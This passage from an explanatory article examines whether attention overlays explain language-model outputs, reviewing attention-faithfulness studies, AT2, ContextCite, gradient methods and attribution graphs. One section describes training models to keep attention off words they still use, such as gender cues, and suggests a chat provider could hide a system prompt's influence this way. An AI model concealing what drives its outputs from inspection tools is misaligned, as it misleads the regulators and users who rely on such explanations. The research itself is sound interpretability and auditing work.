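Wiegreffe and Pinter studied when attention weights are informative. They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 for single sentences and both news tasks. They dropped the news tasks because shuffling weights reveals little about a task that classifiers can do without them.

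They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For single sentences, the attention weights were similar each time. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives look less remarkable.

Next, they trained an adversary, a complete second model that imitates the original's predictions but uses different weights. It minimises

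$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(a_a \,\|\, a_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ controls how much the second term counts. This avoids the complaint about swapped weights, because the adversary computes its own.

The adversary worked well for film reviews. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905. For diabetes, it matched the original's F1 of 0.775 when its weights differed by 0.409, but its F1 fell to 0.690 when they differed by 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the results mostly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although they think Jain and Wallace's search made it look much easier than it is.

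The last test reused the weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. Weights that pick out useful words should help this model too.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
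| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than the ones the simple model learned for itself on every task. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on single sentences and film reviews. They did well on anaemia, but there they were also closer to the original weights.

This is good evidence that ordinary training tends to put weight on useful words. It is weaker evidence that the weights explain a particular prediction, since a list of generally useful words could help the simple model without describing how the original model used them. The film-review adversary's highlights were a poor guide to the useful words, yet it was as accurate as the original, presumably because its recurrent network had moved the evidence to the positions it attended to. But since the adversary is a different model, its weights don't prove that the original's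 were wrong.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little weight on chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

where $m$ is the total attention weight on the chosen words. The penalty is zero if those words get no weight and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1.

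In one task, models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the models to use gender. A recurrent model was right 96.4% of the time with words such as "she" and "Mr." in the text, and 93.3% without them. The penalty cut the attention on these words from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

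A test with BERT gave clearer evidence. Each film review was followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, so a model that ignored the review could only guess. The penalty reduced the largest weight that any head gave to the review from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, but BERT's accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.7%. Without the review, its accuracy was 50.4%. Checking every head separately wouldn't have revealed that the model used the review.

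Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models could still use words that received little attention. Recurrent models moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention step. A model that identified gender was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set its attention weights on gendered pronouns to zero. A model with no way to move information made the vectors for those words much longer, so that a tiny weight still had an effect. Kobayashi and colleagues' method of weighting by vector length should detect the longer vectors, but it can't identify information that has moved to another word.

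The method also worked on models that write text, which is closer to what a chat model does. In English-to-German translation, a light penalty cut the weight on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A heavier penalty cut the weight to 1.1% but lowered the score to 20.6. In simpler tasks, such as reversing a sequence, some models attended one or two positions away from the right token, so an overlay would have shaded a nearby token instead.

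Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies from the surgeon task, 50 for each kind of attention. For every biography, they said whether gender had influenced the prediction. At the end of each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what had driven the model:

| Attention | Predictions judged influenced by gender | Rating of highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
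| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy. The students distrusted Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary because it usually put all its weight on one uninformative word. The model trained to keep its attention off gender words still highlighted sensible words like "medicine", and the students trusted it almost as much as the ordinary model.

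The study had only three participants and didn't establish how many individual predictions gender had changed, so nobody can tell whether 66% was close to correct. But a clean-looking overlay did persuade the participants that a biased model was ignoring gender. Pruthi and colleagues worry that a company could mislead regulators this way. A chat provider could in principle use the same method to hide the influence of a system message that favours its own products, so an overlay from the provider is poor evidence that hidden instructions had no effect.

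### From classifiers to chat models

The numbers in this dispute don't transfer to a chat model. The recurrent classifiers had one attention row per text, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 for each token it writes. A chat model also chooses among many thousands of tokens, which should make it harder to find different weights that leave the output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that, even in the original study, random shuffling less often found such weights for questions about CNN articles, where the model had to pick out a name. If the colour head's weight moved from "blue" to "red", the model might well answer "Red", unless other heads had also copied the right colour.

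In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) examine the same question in models that generate text. They added a fixed bonus to the scaled attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not get significantly better at using earlier context. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

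Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than causing it. The experiment is too weak to establish that. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's term in the softmax by about 7.4. Attention to the tokens given the bonus rose by only about 20%, which is surprisingly small unless they already had about four-fifths of the weight. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that attention sinks may have absorbed the bonus further away.

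Another of their arguments seems backwards. They report that OPT-1.3B recalled distant facts better than Llama-3.2-1B, and say this is the opposite of what one would expect from the models' attention. But OPT's attention also fell off less with distance, so the comparison fits the idea that attention matters.

Similar weights can also accompany different outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. A few heads may have behaved differently, since these are averages, but an overlay that averages all the heads would have looked almost the same in both cases.

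In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) replaced the attention weights during training instead of afterwards. They trained text-generating models of about 500 million parameters in which these weights were the same for every input. The models kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language tasks, though this figure overstates their performance because random guessing averages 39.9% on the same tasks. When only every other layer had fixed attention weights, the models often matched the standard one.

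Fixed weights would make the question about Ben's car much harder to answer. If Ben's sentence came first instead of second, "blue" would be in a different position, but a head with fixed weights would still attend to the old one. Xue and colleagues found that input-dependent weights helped, particularly on a test that requires the wider context.

Some heads may work almost as well with fixed attention weights. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced the attention weights of 25% of a model's heads with fixed average patterns halfway through training. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. They chose the heads whose patterns varied least between texts; choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase. Such heads add nearly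 the same shading to an averaged overlay for every text, so a tool could reasonably leave them out or subtract their usual pattern.

These training results don't show that a finished chat model would give the same output if its attention weights were swapped, because the models tested could adapt during training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention weights are learned together with the rest of the model applies here.

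A more precise test changes a single weight. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a method, taken from Ortu and colleagues, that multiplies one head's attention weight from one chosen position to another by a constant. In the car example, a researcher could halve the colour head's weight on "blue" and measure how far the probability of "Blue" falls. A large fall would show that the weight mattered, but a small one would be harder to interpret because another head might have copied the colour from "blue" or from "car".

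## Whether the weights predict the effect of removing a token

Testing the effect of the word "blue" requires removing it from the prompt and running the model again, because halving one head's weight on it tests only that head. A reader who sees "blue" shaded will usually expect its removal to change the answer, so a good overlay should predict which removals change the answer.

### Two measures of influence

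Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that tokens influence a model's output if removing them would substantially affect it. They use two measures to judge any method that scores parts of the input, which they call sources. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage.

The top-$k$ drop measures how far the log-probability of the output $Y$ falls when one removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores from the input $X$:

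$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without its top } k \text{ sources})$$

In the earlier invented figures, the probability of "Blue" is 0.98 with the full prompt and 0.30 without "blue". An overlay that scores "blue" highest therefore has a top-1 drop of 1.18, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 3.3. If another overlay scores "Ben" highest, and removing "Ben" lowers the probability only to 0.70, its top-1 drop is 0.34.

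The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. One removes random sets of sources and, after each removal, adds up the scores of the remaining sources and measures the probability of the original output. A higher sum should go with a higher probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

Averaging the colour head and the idle head gave "red" a score of 0.035, "Ben" 0.085 and "blue" 0.335. Here are five removals, with invented probabilities:

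| Removed | Sum of remaining scores | Probability of "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.420 | 0.99 |
| "Ben" | 0.370 | 0.70 |
| "red" and "Ben" | 0.335 | 0.90 |
| "blue" | 0.120 | 0.30 |
| "red" and "blue" | 0.085 | 0.35 |

The LDS is 0.8 because two neighbouring pairs, both involving "red", are in the wrong order. The score of "red" is positive, so removing it lowers the sum, but the probability of "Blue" rises because the prompt no longer mentions a competing colour. If "red" had a score of −0.10, the two orders would match and the LDS would be 1.

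### Problems with removing tokens

Without "Ben", the second sentence reads "has a blue car", which few people would write. Random removal damages the text much more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues drop each source with probability one half, so if the sources are single words, a 200-word passage shrinks to about 100 scattered words. A model has seen little text like this in training, so some of the change in its output may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of any particular word.

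*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages results over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a special mask token. Each has side effects. Deletion, for example, shifts every later token. Most chat models also have no mask token.

Blocking attention to one token changes the weights on the others. In the colour head's row, the tokens other than "blue" had a total weight of 0.35. With "blue" masked, the softmax scales their weights up to sum to 1, so "Ben" rises from 0.15 to 0.43 and "red" from 0.05 to 0.14. The head's output changes from (0.40, 2.75) to (1.14, 0.43). Subtracting only what the head had copied from "blue" would have left (0.40, 0.15). The measured effect therefore includes extra copying from "red" and "Ben" as well as the loss of "blue".

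Redundant tokens cause a different problem. If the prompt said twice that Ben's car was blue, removing either statement might leave the probability at 0.98, while removing both might lower it to 0.30. A tool that removed one sentence at a time would then score both statements as irrelevant.

Random removal largely solves this. When a given statement is present, the probability is always 0.98. When it is absent, the other is present half the time, so the probability averages 0.64. The estimated effect of each statement is therefore 0.34.

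A token can also be influential without being relevant. Removing the marker that opens the assistant's turn might stop the model from answering at all, though the marker contains nothing about Ben. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support. A sentence may support an answer that the model would have given without it, so influence scores can miss sentences worth citing.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

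Serrano and Smith ran an early test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it found that attention weights helped predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better. Setting a weight to zero is a narrower test than removing the token, because the token can still affect the answer through the vectors at other positions.

A chat model has many attention heads, so one also has to choose which heads' weights to use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is given a report of an American football game and lists a kicker's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated text, and the token with the highest average score across all heads seemed arbitrary.

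An earlier method, *ContextCite* (2024), which Cohen-Wang and Madry developed with two other researchers, doesn't use attention. It removes random sets of sources, records the probability of the original output each time, and fits a simple formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the source's influence score. The left side is the log-odds of the output, which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is a rise in log-odds from 3.89 to 4.60.

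The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets many of the $w_i$ to exactly zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sources. But each new answer requires its own set of runs.

Attribution with Attention, or AT2, is the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose to avoid this cost. It uses the same kind of formula but calculates each source's score from attention weights:

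$$s_j = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\; \bar{a}_j^{(l,h)}$$

For each head, $\bar{a}_j^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that source $j$ received, averaged over the output tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ determines how much that head counts. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 such coefficients, which are the same for every prompt. If training set the coefficient to 1 for the colour head and 0 for the idle head, "blue" would score 0.65 and the start token would score 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the start token under the plain average.

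Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model on each with 32 random removals, masking attention to the removed tokens in every layer and head. They adjusted the coefficients over 1,000 steps to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the log-odds of the model's original sentences.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Methods like ContextCite need at least 32 runs per explanation to do comparably well, so AT2 needs less computation overall after roughly 2,000 explanations. Applying it to a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights because it used FlashAttention.

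Developers may not have to train AT2 themselves. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists it with pretrained coefficients for a few popular models, including Phi-4-mini.

### How well AT2 predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on the text in a prompt and on the thoughts that a reasoning model writes before its answer:

| | Text in the prompt | Model's own thoughts |
|---|---|---|
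| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B |
| General training data | Dolly 15k (instructions) | AGIEval (law, logic and maths problems) |
| Test data | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | DROP, Global Opinions QA |

They sampled 400 examples from each test dataset and treated every sentence of an answer as a separate output to explain. For each sentence, they measured the top-5 drop and the LDS. They compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients, and ContextCite using 32 to 256 removals.

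AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both measures, and did about as well as ContextCite did when it used a substantial number of removals. The difference from averaged attention was most striking on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. That model's attention weights evidently contained information about which tokens mattered, but averaging the heads obscured it.

Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since AT2 learned from removals and was also measured by them. It is more impressive that coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as those from the task itself, and that coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. AT2 seems to find heads that are useful across many prompts.

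There is no obvious shortcut for finding these heads. The largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly across layers in the other two models, so these results give little support to a rule like "show the last layer".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on either measure. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from two passages, and most of the other passages are distractions. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again, which improved its answers on a set of 4,000 questions. Choosing passages by AT2 score helped more than choosing them by averaged attention or by ContextCite with 32 removals. They had trained the coefficients for this test on HotpotQA.

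*AttnTrace* (2025) also uses attention weights to trace an output back to the texts responsible for it. It focuses on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads, and knowledge corruption, where the attacker plants false information. It claims significantly better performance than the best earlier methods. But finding a planted passage is easier to check than ranking every word, and it doesn't require the weights to be accurate for ordinary text.

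The results for the model's thoughts were similar. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's thoughts are often far longer than its answer, so a reader may want to know which sentences in them affected the answer. In one randomly chosen example, the question was how often television news favours the governing party. Averaged attention highlighted nearly all the thoughts. ContextCite with 256 removals highlighted 9 sentences, and AT2 highlighted 13, including 7 of those 9. AT2 was clearly more selective than averaged attention, but its list still differed quite a lot from ContextCite's.

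AT2 also has limits that better coefficients wouldn't remove. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of tokens. It was trained and tested on whole sentences of output, so the results don't show how well it works when a reader clicks a single token like "Blue".

### Tokens that make the answer less likely

An attention weight can't be negative, so an overlay gives "red" a pale tint of the same colour as "blue", even though the removal table shows that "red" lowered the probability of "Blue". The overlay doesn't distinguish tokens that raised the probability of the answer from tokens that lowered it.

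Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 would probably attend to tokens relevant to both. If it then writes "cat", some of the highlighted tokens were evidence for "dog".

Liu and colleagues measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the token with the largest score, removes it, and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction moves in the direction that the score implies. For attention, whose scores are never negative, confidence should fall. If it rises, they count a violation. The average violation rates were:

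| Score | Older attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | not tested | 43.4% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | not tested | 21.2% |

In two transformers, the token with the most attention was barely more likely than a random one to have raised the model's confidence. Both models answered questions about images, and the attention weights came from the last layer only, so the weights may predict a token's effect better or worse in chat models. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for vector length helped only a little. This makes sense because lengths, like attention weights, can't be negative, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered confidence.

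Multiplying each weight by its gradient works better because the gradient is negative when more attention to a token would lower the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates to the missing sign, but their results suggest this is only part of the problem. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 2%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and using only its size gave 15%, even though those scores could never be negative. Raw attention probably often chose tokens with almost no effect, and the direction of a tiny effect is nearly random.

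AT2 can produce negative scores because its coefficients can be negative. If a head tended to attend to colours that compete with the right answer, training could give that head a negative coefficient, and "red" might get a negative score. This would work only if a head attended to competing answers fairly reliably.

A simpler solution is to show attention and removal effects side by side. LogisticLens, a web demo hosted by the University of Virginia, does this for the smallest version of GPT-2, which runs in the user's browser. The user types a sentence and picks a position, and the demo shows the likely next tokens and a strip of attention over the earlier tokens. Clicking a token in the strip reruns the model with that token masked. Predictions that the token made more likely are marked in green, and those it made less likely in red.

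The same prompt token can have both effects. In the car example, "blue" would probably be shaded green when explaining the answer "Blue" and red when explaining "Red", so the reader has to choose an answer to explain before a single shade can describe the token's influence.

### Other scores an overlay could show

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to an input token's vector. To compute it, the software runs the model forwards, then uses the chain rule from calculus to work backwards from the probability of "Blue" to that vector. For their comparison with AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which gives each token a size but no sign. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector keeps the sign and roughly estimates the effect of setting the vector to zero.

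The estimate can be poor because it is based on small changes, and removing a word is a larger one. When "Blue" has a probability of 0.98, a small change in its raw score before the final softmax changes that probability about one-thirteenth as much as it would at 0.50. A token that was essential to the answer can therefore have a small gradient. Using the raw score or the log-odds instead of the probability avoids this problem, but the estimate is still based on small changes.

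Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a blank input and the real one. The average reflects the whole change between the two inputs, but each point requires another forward and backward pass.

Gradients can also improve attention scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method called Grad-ELLM, which combines what a head copies from a token with the direction that would raise the output's raw score. In its basic form, the score at one layer is

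$$H_j = \max\bigl(0,\; a_j\; g \cdot v_j\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the raw score with respect to the attention output, and $v_j$ is the value vector. (In practice, Huang and Chan replace $a_j$ with a less sharply peaked version of the query-key match.)

With the earlier value vectors and an invented gradient of (−0.5, 1), "blue" gets 0.65 × 4 = 2.60 and "red" gets 0.05 × (−2) = −0.10. The negative sign correctly shows that "red" works against "Blue". Taking the maximum with zero then replaces the −0.10 with zero, which keeps the picture simple but hides the evidence for the other answer.

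*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output's raw score, divides it among the parts of the previous layer, and repeats this down to the input. The total stays the same at every layer. If the raw score of "Blue" is 8, two units that contributed 6 and 2 get relevance of 6 and 2. If the first unit received 3 from "blue" and 1 from "Ben", its relevance of 6 splits into 4.5 for "blue" and 1.5 for "Ben".

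Early versions of LRP for transformers propagated relevance through the attention blocks but skipped the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, has rules suited to transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a way to compute it in one backward pass, using slightly different rules from ordinary gradients at attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so it takes about as much computation as a gradient. But keeping the total relevance constant doesn't guarantee that each token's share matches the effect of removing it, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where the two differ.

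Direct ablation measures those effects without approximation, apart from the side effects of removal. It is also the slowest option, because removing each token of an 8,000-token prompt in turn takes 8,000 runs, many more than a ContextCite-style fit needs.

Some tools remove words without measuring their influence on the chat model's output. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) represents a prompt as the sum of its words' GloVe vectors, which are fixed and unrelated to the chat model, and scores each word by how much the sum changes without it. The method never runs the chat model, so "blue" would get the same score whichever output token the reader clicked and whatever the model had answered.

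### Attention compared with other scores in newer models

Huang and Chan compared several of these scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which, like most chat models, write text from left to right. In one test, they removed 5% of the input's tokens at a time, starting with the highest scores, and tracked how often the model's classification changed. The table gives the area under that curve, so a higher number means that the score found influential tokens sooner. IMDb consists of film reviews, and BoolQ asks true-or-false questions about a passage. The times are for Llama on one IMDb review:

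| Score | Llama, IMDb | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, BoolQ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.234 | not given |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.302 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.281 | 6.45 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.266 | 0.32 |
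| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.258 | 45.20 |

Value Zeroing measures what happens when it sets token representations to zero, so it is a form of ablation and needs many runs.

Attention did very well on film reviews, where it nearly matched Value Zeroing on Llama and beat it on Mistral. But on BoolQ with Llama, it was hardly better than random, while gradients did much better. The reverse test, which starts with no tokens and adds those with the highest scores first, showed the same weakness. On BoolQ with Llama, attention got 0.189, compared with 0.209 for random scores and 0.101 for input × gradient, where lower is better. The BoolQ result is probably more relevant to a chat overlay, because answering a question about a passage is closer to the car example than judging a review is.

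Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Methods that give tokens higher scores keep more text, which alone can improve their results. On IMDb with Llama, random scores beat attention by 0.132 to 0.052, but they kept about 80 words on average while attention kept about 17. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

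After this correction, attention was clearly better than random at choosing tokens to keep, averaging 0.461 and 0.493 for the two models, compared with 0.365 and 0.427 for random scores. When the test removed high-scoring tokens instead, attention got 0.507 and 0.768, while random scores got 0.499 and 0.779. This version of the test zeroes token vectors, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may still be unlike natural text. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the text remained.

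Attention looked better in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. It had the highest average of any method for choosing tokens to keep (0.619, against 0.510 for random scores) and came a close second to Grad-ELLM for choosing tokens to remove (0.416 against 0.420). Grad-ELLM had an advantage in these tests because Huang and Chan gave it the number of layers that scored best on the same measures for each dataset and model.

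In another experiment on the two smaller models, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original run while changing the input, so removing a word could no longer shift attention to other words. Several other methods then consistently did better than attention, and they conclude that some words receive attention without having much effect on the output. But all their attention scores come from the last layer, and they didn't test AT2, so a learned combination of heads might still do better on questions like those in BoolQ.

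## What attention weights leave out of the model's reasoning

Even if an overlay shaded each token by exactly how far the probability of "Blue" would fall without that token, a reader would learn only which words mattered to the answer, not what the model computed from them.

### Two procedures with the same overlay

Two models could both answer the question about Ben's car correctly but use different methods. The ownership model works out who owns which car and reports the colour of Ben's. The next-colour model takes the name from the question, finds where it appeared earlier, and reports the first colour after it. Both rely on "Ben's" in the question and on "Ben" and "blue" in the second sentence. Removing any of these words would make both models less able to answer, so even a perfect influence overlay could shade the prompt identically for both.

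If the second sentence were "Ben hates green but has a blue car", a model that looks for the colour of Ben's car would still answer "Blue", but a model that picks the next colour after Ben's name would answer "Green". Influence scores describe how one answer depends on the words of one prompt. With a description of the procedure, readers can also predict what the model will do with other prompts, which is usually why people want an explanation.

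Attention weights may also fail to show how a model does arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model added numbers with separate circuits for the last digit and the approximate size of the result. It describes these circuits in terms of features, the learned and labelled directions that Kamath and colleagues later used to explain attention scores. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for sums like 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. An overlay for the answer to 26 + 39 would probably shade both numbers whether the model added them this way or carried the 1 the way children are taught.

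### A step with no token to shade

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude Haiku 3.5 completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it could have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". An overlay might well shade "capital" and "Dallas" in both cases, and it could never shade "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt.

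To find out which route the model took, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output. They first trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they kept the attention weights from the original run and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product:

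$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source feature is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target feature. To use invented figures, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 2 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 6. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of all such contributions. The researchers then removed the weakest parts of the graph and grouped similar features by hand.

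In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

Because the graph describes a substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the original model:

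| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model no longer completes the prompt with a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

In the last and most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a run in which the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The model then answered with the capital of California. The original prompt stayed the same, so only the change to the model's internal vectors can account for the new answer. If the model had relied entirely on the shortcut from "Dallas", the replacement shouldn't have produced that answer.

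*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B. It used the model's own neurons, the individual units of its feed-forward layers, so it didn't need to train a substitute. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the output. The hidden step therefore isn't limited to Claude or to the features that Anthropic trained.

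Sometimes a token that looks meaningless holds the hidden information. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. A reader who clicked "rabbit" and saw the line break highlighted darkly would probably take it for an attention sink. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

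*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer tool that can sometimes show words that attention weights leave out. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change to the vector at one position affects the tokens the model writes there or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For a particular vector, it gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

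An interface could show a few such words beside each shaded token, perhaps "Texas" beside "Dallas". But the basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its lists for the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for a smaller, 18-layer model. Without corrections for the prompt, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The correction terms close that gap, but nobody can interpret them. When a request for malware used deliberately garbled spelling, these terms accounted for nearly everything at the garbled words,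 so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

The suppression tests also have a weakness, because the method guarantees some of the effects on other features in advance. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

The graphs' most important limitation for an overlay is that they take the attention weights as given. They can show what happened to information after a head copied it, but not why the head attended to that position. In one example, a model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already written. The graph gave "National" almost no influence on the remaining letters, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by changing where heads attended, which the graph leaves out.

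Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless when the interesting part is which position the model attends to, as in the multiple-choice question about the Second World War.

Researchers have begun to fill this gap. Kamath and colleagues added their explanations of attention scores to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia hosts a version of the Dallas graph for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that has separate nodes for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides an attention score into contributions from interpretable features and measures how much remains unexplained. One kind of feature it studies is the binding feature, which links things that belong together, such as "Ben" and "blue" in the car example.

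### Facts that come from the feed-forward layers

The answer "Blue" is in the prompt, but "Austin" isn't. The model has to get it from what it learned in training, and much of that work seems to happen in the feed-forward layers. In a basic version, such a layer computes

$$m_i = \sigma(x_i W^{\text{in}})\, W^{\text{out}}$$

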